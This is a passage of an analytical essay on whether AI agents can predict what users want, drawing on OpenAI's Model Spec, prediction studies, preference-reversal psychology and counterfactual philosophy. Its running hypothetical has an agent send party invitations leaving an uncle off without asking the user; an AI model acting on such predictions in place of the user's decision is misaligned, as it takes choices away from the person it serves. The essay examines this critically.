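OpenAI has gone furthest in making it written policy that models should infer what users want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI says it wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to use judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. "Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach", OpenAI said, as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI also said that its current models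 do not fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The new Spec also limits what a model may do with its inferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length another passage that bears directly on the dispute about the uncle. The model should consider how the user might respond to more information or more time to think, and may raise such points, but should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made.

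That passage rules out inviting the uncle on the grounds that the user would probably agree to it eventually. It is less clear whether it also rules out leaving him off because the user would probably say to do that if asked this afternoon, since much ordinary delegation depends on acting on such predictions.

Mowshowitz also reproduces an example in which better prediction would not remove the need to ask. A user tells the agent to order chicken pad thai from anywhere nearby for under $20. The agent can see an old order confirmation in which the user told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, the agent should neither ignore the allergy nor add a note about it without asking. It should mention what it found and offer to add the note. The agent can be almost certain the user would say yes, but adding the note silently raises a privacy concern because the user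 disclosed the allergy to one restaurant and never told the agent. Mowshowitz accepts the default but thinks the example is a poor one, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order it. He also thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### Unstated requirements in code

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, tested whether models could guess unstated requirements. They took 49 short Python exercises from a public collection, each with a full description of what the code should do. They deleted some requirements from each description and turned them into hidden tests. The model saw only the shortened description and one visible test, which it could pass without knowing the hidden requirements.

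Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, both since superseded, wrote five solutions to each exercise. Claude's solutions passed the visible test 94.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1's passed 92.7% of the time. Among the solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% of Claude's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one hidden requirement. With so few exercises, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

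A reader could guess some of the hidden requirements, but others were close to arbitrary. One shortened description asked for the unique elements of a list, and the deleted requirement was to sort them in ascending order. Neither model ever did so, but a developer might equally want the elements sorted or left in their original order. Another exercise asked for a sorted copy of a list. The full description called for ascending order if the sum of the first and last numbers was odd and descending order if it was even. No reader of the shortened version could have guessed that, so failing the exercise isn't evidence that a model is bad at reading intentions. One person's judgment also defined the "intent" behind each exercise, as Haing and colleagues acknowledge. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what they chose to delete, and it doesn't measure the share of real code that violates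 what developers want.

For 45 of the 47 exercises that counted for Claude, and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1, the solutions that passed the visible test either all met every hidden requirement or none did. An agent can estimate its confidence by producing several answers and checking how often they agree. Claude's solutions to the list exercise all left the elements unsorted, so an agent using this method would have been very confident in that choice. Agreement between samples measures how consistently the model fills a gap, and it can be high even when the user would fill the gap differently.

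A model can also satisfy an unstated wish without predicting it. The exercise on prime factors had the same hidden requirement of ascending order, and every solution from both models met it, but the usual method of finding prime factors already produces them in that order.

### Predicting particular people

Researchers can test more closely whether a model predicts a given user by comparing its answers with that person's own. The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o, made this comparison on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's circumstances and opinions. The simulations gave the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers.

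For the 2026 revision, the researchers reran everything with Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 questions that were too close to the interviewer's, and compared the simulations with simpler ways of guessing. The second column of figures gives the average distance between predicted and actual choices in five games played for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

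| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers right | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, or average choice, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

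The survey column is the best evidence for prediction. A model given someone's age, sex, race and politics barely beat a rule that gave everyone the most common answer, but giving it what the person had said about their life added about nine points. When it also had the person's other survey answers, its accuracy was two-thirds of the way from that rule's accuracy to people's consistency with their own answers. Its answers also reflected the individual. In a check on 200 participants, this simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. A simulation given only demographic details agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 75% of the time.

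Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

In the games, no simulation working from a prompt predicted people's choices reliably better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, whatever personal evidence the prompt included. Park and colleagues attribute this to the simulated players choosing too much like people trying to maximize their earnings. They also suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This matters for agents because leaving someone off a guest list is more like making a choice in one of these games than like giving an opinion in a survey.

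*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less favourable result. An earlier project, Twin-2K-500, had collected over 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans and built a twin of each person by putting those answers in a prompt. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The participants and their twins answered the same questions, such as whether they would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job.

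The accuracy measure gives partial credit. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Across 161 outcomes, the twins averaged 0.748, while random answers averaged 0.629. The same model averaged 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The difference between 0.746 and the full twin's 0.748 could be chance. Over two hours of questions about each person therefore improved accuracy very little.

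Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did so too. The average correlation was 0.20, which is weak but higher than the 0.08 for the model with no personal information. Park and colleagues' 2024 study had reported much higher correlations, partly because it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do fairly well on that measure using only information about which answers are popular.

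The newer model may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions probably explain more. In the revised interview study, the richest simulation predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new situations, and an agent partway through a task usually faces one too. But the agent may have evidence about the specific choice it faces, such as the user's message to a cousin about the uncle, while the twins had only general questionnaires.

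Neither study shows how well a model predicts from the kinds of records an agent can see. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) similarly notes that published work lacks twins built from the mixed customer data companies already hold. Park and colleagues mention earlier research in which a model used a record of someone's everyday computer activity to predict their later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Such a record is closer to what an agent has than a two-hour interview is.

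### Dividing by people's own consistency

These studies often report a single number that sounds better than the raw accuracy. Park and colleagues announced in 2024 that their simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. They divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers:

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency.

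Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives about 0.85. By the same method, the Twin-2K-500 project reported 0.88 from a raw accuracy of 72%. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the model predicts people's answers as accurately as they reproduce those answers when asked again.

The adjustment is reasonable, because if someone answers a question differently two weeks later, it seems unfair to expect a model to get it right every time. But the ratio makes easy predictions look impressive. Dividing the figures in the table in the same way gives 0.75 for predicting the most common answer for everyone and 0.92 for the best simulation.

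The ratio can also be misleading when answers are unstable, because it can exceed 1. Suppose a person answers yes with probability 0.7 each time they are asked, independently of their earlier answers. Two of their answers agree if both are yes or both are no, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.70 / 0.58 = 1.21, and it appears to predict the person's answers better than the person can.

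The model has no special insight. Comparing two of the person's answers involves two chances for an unusual one to turn up, while comparing a fixed prediction with one answer involves only one. In general, if the person gives their more common answer with probability p, always predicting that answer scores

p / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Chance of the more common answer | Person agrees with themselves | Fixed prediction is right | Normalized accuracy |
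|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The score peaks at about 1.21, when p is about 0.71. The first and last rows are more troubling, because both have a score of 1. In the last row, the person has a firm answer and the model predicts it correctly. In the first, the person is equally likely to give either answer, so any prediction scores 1. If the user would say "leave him out" on half of all afternoons and "invite him" on the other half, a model with no information about the family would still score 1 for predicting whether the user would invite the uncle.

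A model can therefore exceed the participants' own consistency, and the finding that Claude covered two-thirds of the distance to it is only a rough guide. Real answers are also less independent than those in the example. People may remember what they said two weeks earlier and repeat it, which raises their consistency and lowers the model's score. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with that of people whom the survey's own researchers re-interviewed over several years. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of the 131 comparable questions, so the standard they set for the model was fairly demanding.

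In the same check, the questions people answered less reliably over the years also tended to be the ones they answered less consistently after two weeks. Researchers could therefore make the scores more informative by asking people the same questions several times, sometimes in different words, and reporting the model's accuracy separately for answers that stayed the same and answers that changed. High accuracy on the stable answers would be evidence that a model can predict formed preferences. When a person's answers change, the model could at best learn how often the person gives each one.

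## How people form a preference at the moment of choice

Psychologists have found that the preference a person states can depend on how somebody asks for it. This is harder to explain than an answer that changes over time, which may only mean that the person changed their mind or was careless once. Many psychologists conclude that people often form a preference as they answer. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state a preference, such as an open question, a list of options or a price.

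Standard theories of choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference should put the options in the same order. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), compares this with finding the heavier of two objects, which gives the same result whether they are placed on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a scale. Similarly, a person who would choose a week in Crete over a week in Norway should also put a higher price on the week in Crete. If they choose Crete but price Norway higher, it is hard to say which they prefer.

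### Two bets in Las Vegas

In three laboratory experiments for *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), people chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a high probability of a modest win, and the other had a low probability of a large one. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the long shot. The researchers then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it with customers who bought their own chips. One pair of bets was:

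- **Safer bet:** an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets win 9 chips on average (11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9, and 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9), so either is a reasonable choice.

Players first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. A spin of the roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, the player sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the player had to play it. The player's price determined only whether the sale went through, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

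Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher, so knowing that a player had chosen the safer bet barely helped predict which bet they would price higher.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) analysed 53 complete games by 44 players. Across the ten attractive pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a long shot, players chose the safer bet 47% of the time, and in 81% of those cases they priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time. If careless answers had caused the reversals, the two rates should have been more similar.

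Players also faced ten pairs of bets that lost money on average, and said how much they would pay to avoid playing each bet. In 76% of the cases where they chose a small chance of a large loss over a large chance of a small loss, they then offered more to avoid the bet they had chosen than the other. A taste for gambling or a habit of asking high prices could have produced the reversals with attractive bets, but either would have made these reversals less common.

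The stakes were low. According to the original report, players used 5-cent chips in 32 of the 53 games and 25-cent chips in only three, though Slovic later gave the value of a chip as 25 cents. At 5 cents a chip, each of the two bets above was worth 45 cents on average.

A person with inconsistent preferences can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose a player would choose the safer bet over the long shot, but values the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. The dealer buys the safer bet from the player for 8 chips, sells the player the long shot for 12, and offers to swap the long shot for the safer bet, which the player prefers. The player has the original bet back but is 4 chips poorer, and the dealer can start again. Some people in the early experiments kept to their answers even though this made them what economists call a "money pump".

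### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Slovic describes several attempts by economists to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent between two bets, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, people still reversed their preferences. Another team got much the same result after raising the payoffs and making one bet in each pair better on average. Robert Reilly (1982) put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses. He saw somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

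Two later experiments, by Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994), eliminated the reversals in market settings where people repeated the task, got feedback and were harshly penalised for inconsistency. This result fits two interpretations. People may have had a consistent ordering all along and stopped making mistakes with practice, or they may have had no single ordering until the penalties taught them to be consistent. Either way, people make many decisions without that kind of training. For example, a family decides only once whether to invite an estranged uncle to a seventieth birthday.

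Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) worked out what caused the inconsistency. Either people's preferences were circular, so that they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, or the price they put on a bet did not match what they would choose when offered that bet or cash. To separate the two explanations, the researchers added a third option, a sum of cash between the prices a person had put on the two bets.

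Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $6 and the long shot at $10. The researchers then offer a choice between $8 and the long shot. If the person takes the $8, they have overpriced the long shot, because they said it was worth $10. If they prefer the long shot to $8, and $8 to the safer bet, their preferences are circular, because they also chose the safer bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

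The term "overpricing" is slightly misleading. It means that the price was higher than the person's choices implied, but Slovic points out that this doesn't make the choice the true preference and the price an error.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

Psychologists have identified several ways in which a question affects the preference people form when answering it. One is compatibility, which means that people give more weight to whichever feature of an option matches the form of the answer. A price is a sum of money, so someone naming a price focuses on the amounts they could win. They seem to start from the largest win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. Starting from 79 chips, a player could easily stop above 12, the most the safer bet can pay.

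If this explanation is right, people should reverse less often when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports an experiment that replaced some of the cash prizes with things like a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. So compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect, but something else must account for the rest.

People also reverse their preferences in choices that don't involve gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they valued the later one more 75% of the time.

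Having to pick one option tends to push people toward the one that is better on the most important feature, because they can easily defend that choice. This is called the prominence effect. In one study, 67% of people asked to choose between two road safety programmes chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life.

Other people got the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. If someone wrote a cost for the life-saving programme that was below its actual cost of $55 million, the researchers inferred that they would reject it at the actual cost. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured that programme. Both tasks require people to trade lives against money, but the second also requires them to state the rate of exchange.

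Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. As the researchers had predicted, people tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of respondents reversed their preference in this way. The price is not necessarily the more honest answer, because people have better reasons for wanting clean air and much more practice at pricing computers.

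### The order in which reasons come to mind

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest that people work out what they want by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory, usually without noticing. They ask what is good about an option, and when they run out of answers they ask what is bad about it. This is known as query theory.

The order in which people think of an option's attractions and drawbacks matters because remembering one thing can temporarily block another. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and is about to recall their new phone number when a customer service agent reads out the old one. The person then can't remember the new number. Similarly, someone who thinks first of an option's attractions may then have trouble thinking of its drawbacks.

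In the 1980s, Stephen Hoch asked people to list reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they wouldn't, and varied which list came first. People produced more reasons for the first list, and those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch added a delay between the lists and the prediction, the first list lost this advantage and the second had more influence.

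The wording of a task may unintentionally set the order in which people look for good and bad points. People choosing one CD out of three look for good points first, while people rejecting one look for bad points first. The questions "Shall I invite your uncle?" and "Shall I leave your uncle out?" might likewise lead a user to recall different memories first, although these studies did not test such questions.

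Query theory also offers an explanation for the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan found that sellers tended to think of an object's merits earlier than buyers did. When the researchers made each side first consider the reasons it usually considered later, the gap between the two prices shrank or vanished. The more common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their review of the research, Ericson and Fuster still consider loss aversion the leading explanation, though they think it may need refining. The two explanations may be compatible, since the order of people's thoughts could help produce loss aversion.

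On Weber and Johnson's account, a person forming a preference draws on memories and past reactions, and the question affects which of them come to mind. Two people with different histories would still tend to give different answers to the same question.

### Revaluing the options to fit the choice

People also change how much they value the features of an option as they move towards choosing it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who imagined they were about to graduate and were looking for a job in marketing.

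In the first experiment, 28 students first rated possible features of a job offer, such as a cubicle or a short commute, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then got two offers. Splendor, a department store chain, offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but its salary was $600 below the industry average of $40,000 and it gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered $800 above the average and a better holiday package, but with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. After choosing, the students rated the same features again, and once more a week later.

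In the second experiment, 82 students made the same choice and then chose between two other companies. They gave their final ratings within about 15 minutes of the first choice and 10 minutes of the second. Simon and colleagues combined each student's ratings into a score for how strongly the ratings favoured the job the student chose. The table gives the average scores.

| Choice | Before seeing the offers | Just after choosing | At the final test |
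|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (final test after a week) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Second experiment, first choice (about 15 minutes) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Second experiment, second choice (10 minutes) | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

In every case, people saw the features of the job they chose as better than they had before choosing, and those of the job they rejected as worse. Someone who took the better-paid job might now mind its cubicle less. According to Simon and colleagues, this shift makes it easier to decide between two offers that at first seem almost equally good. Earlier studies had found that most of the shift happens before people commit to a choice, so it isn't just a way of justifying the decision afterwards.

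Simon and colleagues conclude that the shifts are short-lived, disappearing within a week and even within 15 minutes. The one-week result is clear for the ratings of individual features. The 15-minute result holds for three of the four groups in the second experiment, but not for the largest, the 63% of students who chose Bonnie's Best. Their score rose from 0.31 before the offers to 1.19 at the final test, which is why the second row of the table shows so little fading. The researchers have no clear explanation, but they suggest that accepting a cubicle and a long commute for a higher salary may have required more self-conscious thought.

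The students also rated how important each kind of feature was, and these ratings recovered less fully. In the first experiment, the importance ratings for features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and were only 4.75 a week later.

In *The Elasticity of Preferences* (2016), participants repeated the same task six to eight weeks later, by which time their preferences had returned to near their original levels. During the second decision, their preferences shifted again to support whichever option they chose. A person could therefore feel sure of their reasons both times, even if those reasons differed.

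Other constructed preferences seem to last much longer. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes the evidence as mixed, with effects fading within minutes in some studies and lasting as long as years in others. Weber and Johnson cite research in which people who answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more computers over the following months. Simon and colleagues expect a shift to last longer when people are learning about something new, like first-time parents comparing pushchairs, or when they keep going back over the decision.

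The students mostly chose the job that their first ratings already favoured. Simon and colleagues found no sign that the process reverses what people prefer. In these experiments, at least, people constructed their preferences by strengthening a slight initial leaning until it was strong enough to act on.

### The case for inherent preferences

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had found some of the best-known effects of context on choice, argued in 2008 that his field had taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. He accepted that people construct preferences, but he thought many of the demonstrations relied on people's difficulty in judging quantities and trade-offs in absolute terms, which leads them to use whatever comparison is available. He also thought researchers had drawn sweeping conclusions from unusual tasks.

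Simonson describes being satisfied with how he slept until he came across a new pillow and found that he strongly liked it. He took this as a sign of an inherent preference, a stable disposition to like or dislike something that may exist before the person has encountered or even considered it. He expects these dispositions to matter most when people experience the thing itself and have few comparisons to influence them.

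Bettman, Luce and Payne were among the researchers he was criticizing. In 1998, they had called consumer choice "inherently constructive" because people have limited capacity to process information and often lack well-defined preferences. They replied to him in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), arguing that theories of construction had always allowed for stable preferences. Their 1998 article supports this, since they also acknowledged there that people have firm preferences about some things.

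They also pointed out that context can affect how people experience a thing as well as whether they choose it. This is a serious problem for Simonson, who relies on experience to reveal what people inherently like. If the pillow felt wonderful partly because the last hotel's pillows were terrible, his pleasure in it was not a pure measure of a disposition either. They found the word "inherent" unclear and recommended studying the conditions under which preferences stay stable.

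Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with Simonson on the main point but try to combine the two views. They suggest that people have stable dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness, and work out how these apply to a particular product when they encounter it. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a taste for sweet things. Someone who had never seen the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive remote may have wanted lifelike video games for years without having any preference about the remote.

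They express the combination with a formula from Tversky and Simonson (1993):

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S).

Here V is how much a person values option x when choosing from the set of options S. It has a stable part, v(x), and a part that depends on the other options, g(x, S), which is weighted by θ. If θ is zero, the person uses only fixed values. As θ grows, the other options matter more.

Suppose two users can each leave the uncle out or invite him only for drinks after the meal, and that for both of them the stable part favours leaving him out by 1 point. Someone then suggests a third option, seating him next to the user's mother at dinner. Drinks are now the middle option, and people tend to find middle options more attractive. If that is worth 4 points in g, drinks gain only 0.4 points for the user with θ = 0.1, who still leaves him out. For the user with θ = 0.5, drinks gain 2 points,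 which is enough to outweigh the 1-point lead, so this user invites him for drinks.

Kivetz and colleagues argue that effects like the compromise effect depend on stable preferences, because a compromise attracts people only if they already see the other options as extremes, and that requires some ordering of what they want. But Kivetz and colleagues also warn that consistent behaviour doesn't prove that a preference is inherent, because a person may construct the same preference each time they face the same circumstances. This complicates the two-week retests that researchers use to judge predictions. Participants see the same questions in the same form both times, so they could repeat their answers without having held the preference in between.

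The synthesis is plausible, but Kivetz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test. Nobody can yet say whether a dormant preference or something in the shop drew Simonson to his pillow. The formula can fit people's choices without describing how they made them, and it doesn't give the size of θ for a given person or decision.

### Which choices are most open to construction

The two sides disagree more about how preferences form in general than about particular choices. Slovic limits the claim that people form preferences as they choose mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes, surgical treatments and the environment. Someone who has never faced a choice has no earlier decision to recall, but familiarity does not always help. Simon and colleagues note that people can struggle to choose between the chicken and the salmon at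 their favourite restaurant.

The students faced a difficult trade-off between two job offers. Each was better in some ways and worse in others, and neither was clearly better overall. If one job had offered more money, a shorter commute and a private office, the students would have had little reason to change how much they valued each feature.

People are also easily influenced when they have to judge a value in isolation. In informal tests, Weber and Johnson found that people can name the price of a can of Diet Coke or a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago within a few seconds, but take much longer to name something that costs $400. People know a lot about the things they buy but have only a loose sense of what a sum of money is worth to them, so a stray number or comparison can more easily affect their answer when they are asked for a sum. Cleaner air is even harder to price because hardly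 anyone has ever bought it.

The uncle's invitation involves almost all of these difficulties, unlike the sister's vegetarian meal, which involves none. The user has no earlier decision about him to recall, may have to choose between the mother's happiness and a peaceful evening, and has no familiar way to compare the two.

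## Whether there is an answer to predict

If the user will work out what to do about the uncle only when someone asks, an agent that predicts the answer this afternoon may have nothing to be right about. A critic of prediction could put the worry as an argument:

1. A prediction has to be right or wrong about something.
2. A user who has not formed a preference gives it nothing to be right or wrong about.
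3. So when the preference is unformed, a "predicted answer" is not a prediction.

If the conclusion holds, an agent that leaves the uncle off the list has made its own choice rather than estimated the user's.

The second step draws on the psychology of constructed preferences. Slovic opens his review with a joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used the joke to describe three views of preference, and thought the evidence fitted the third best. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply that view to AI and argue that most research on making AI do what people want wrongly treats preferences as fixed targets.

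However, someone can have no preference about a thing and still be certain to give a particular reply when asked, so the lack of a preference doesn't show that there is no answer to predict. The strength of the objection depends on what, if anything, already determines the reply.

### Four open choices

The sister's meal is the easy case because the user knows the answer. The second step of the argument is therefore false, and the agent's 85% reflects only its own uncertainty about that answer.

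Now suppose the restaurant offers free desserts if it can post photographs of the party online. The user has never thought about this, but for years has refused to let anyone put pictures of their mother on the internet. Once they understood the offer, they would turn it down however the agent worded the question. An agent that declines on their behalf is right about what follows from values the user already holds. An inherent preference that the user had never had reason to notice could settle an answer in the same way.

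Researchers who model unformed preferences often have this kind of choice in mind. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user who has only thought of "pet" may recognize "cat" as what they wanted once the assistant suggests it. Saracay and colleagues assume even more, giving each simulated shopper a target item from the start and treating its features as the shopper's preferences. The shopper may never have heard of lug depth, but the model already contains the lug depth they will want, so there is an answer to predict before the shopper could give it.

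It is less clear that real shoppers are like this. Saracay and colleagues tested parts of their model on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. When participants asked for examples before giving a preference about a feature, they went on to give one 85% of the time, compared with 75% when they asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so the result shows that help lets people answer, but not that they would have given the same answer after seeing different examples.

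The wording of the question matters more in another choice. For the same fee, the restaurant offers either a private room or champagne for every guest. If the agent asks the user to pick one, they might take the room because it is easy to justify as better for their mother. If it asks how much each is worth to them, they might name a higher amount for the champagne because they know what champagne costs. Many of the gamblers in Las Vegas reversed their preferences in a similar way.

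The objection needs qualifying, because an agent can correctly predict that the user would take the room if asked to pick. But the evidence doesn't show that the user prefers the room. A different question would have favoured the champagne, so there is no single answer to predict until someone picks a question.

Some people's choices may depend more than others' on the circumstances in which they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares two ways for an AI agent to learn what a person wants, from their statements or from their past choices. People whose choices showed biases more often were harder to predict by either method, especially from their statements. We would expect this if their answers depended more on circumstances and less on stable preferences.

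The user's answer about their uncle may be undetermined even when the wording and circumstances of the question are fixed. Suppose the agent will text "Shall I invite your uncle?" at three o'clock, and the user will read it in a corridor between two meetings. Some of the user's values favour inviting him and others favour leaving him out. The reply may depend on whether they first remember the quarrel or a childhood holiday, and there may be nothing about them at 2:59 that determines which. Kanwal and Tran mention researchers who model this kind of state as a "superposition" that collapses when someone asks, as in quantum mechanics. The researchers use the mathematics to explain why the order of questions changes people's answers.

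The objection is strongest here, but an agent can't easily tell that it is facing such a choice. A user may have decided about the uncle long ago without ever writing about him, or may complain about him every week and still be undecided.

### Forecasting an answer that nothing yet settles

Even in the uncle's case, defenders of prediction can fairly reply that people forecast events that nothing has settled yet. A physicist can give the chance that a radioactive atom will decay this year, although on the usual view nothing about the atom today determines whether it will. A pollster can forecast how undecided voters will vote. The forecast is about what they will do, so it doesn't have to match anything already in their heads, and the election will show whether it was right.

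An agent could do the same by writing down "leave him out, 85%" and then texting the user. The reply would show whether the favoured answer was right, and the replies to many such forecasts would show whether the agent's probabilities were well calibrated. So the second step of the argument is false here too, because the user's reply makes the prediction right or wrong.

But the agent in the dispute doesn't send the text, because it predicts the reply to avoid asking for it. Once it has sent the invitations without the uncle's, there will be no reply to compare with the forecast. Its prediction that the user will say no if asked has become a claim about what the user would have said.

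Philosophers call sentences like the second one counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." An agent that acts on a prediction without asking can later appeal only to a counterfactual about what the user would have answered.

In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) asks how "If she catches the four o'clock train she will be here by five" relates to the matching counterfactual, said after she has missed the train. On the textbook theory, the first sentence is false only if she catches the train and isn't here by five. That theory would absurdly let an agent make both "If I ask, the user will say yes" and "If I ask, the user will say no" true by never asking. Defenders of the theory, such as Frank Jackson and David Lewis, therefore hold that the counterfactual makes a stronger claim. Other philosophers want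 a single account of both sentences.

Edgington's own proposal, which Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* quotes from an earlier paper, is more favorable to prediction. On this proposal, the right value for the counterfactual is the chance that the event had, given the "if" part, just before that part turned out false. If there was an 85% chance at three o'clock that the user would say no if asked, 85% is still the right figure at four, when the agent has not asked, although nothing will now happen to test it.

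Doctors and relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Under the substituted judgment standard, they should make the decision the patient would have made. To find out how well relatives do this, researchers ask people what treatment they would want in some future illness and compare the answers with their relatives' guesses. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, argues that no study of this kind can show that relatives get it wrong, because nobody can observe a hypothetical decision. The studies record what people prefer when they imagine being ill, and they might prefer something else once they are ill.

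The agent could ask the user a week after the party, "Would you have wanted him there?" But the user would then answer knowing how the party went, and perhaps how their mother felt about it.

An agent is still better placed than a relative at a bedside, because its user can reply. It could pick a tenth of its predictions at random, ask the user about those, and see how often it was right. If it did well, that would be good evidence that its other predictions would match the user's answers about as often. But it wouldn't show that the user had a definite answer about the uncle that afternoon, when nobody asked.

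### What the user would have said

Stalnaker begins *A Theory of Conditionals* with the example of Willie Mays, a baseball player. Someone can know whether Mays played in the American League and whether he hit four hundred, and still not know whether he would have hit four hundred if he had played there. Similarly, an agent's records show that it didn't ask and that the user didn't answer, but not what the user would have answered.

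Stalnaker's solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the world most similar to ours in which A happens. So "If the agent had asked, the user would have said no" is true if the user says no in the world most similar to ours in which the agent asks.

He assumes that there is always exactly one such world. In that world the user either says no or doesn't, so one of these must be true:

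- If the agent had asked, the user would have said no.
- If the agent had asked, the user would not have said no.

Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Writing A > C for the counterfactual, it is

(A > C) or (A > not-C).

The principle doesn't quite guarantee that the user would have said yes or would have said no, because "would not have said no" also covers "I don't know", "ask Mum" and silence. We also have to assume that the user would have given a straight answer. That is a large assumption about the uncle, but we can make it for the sake of argument.

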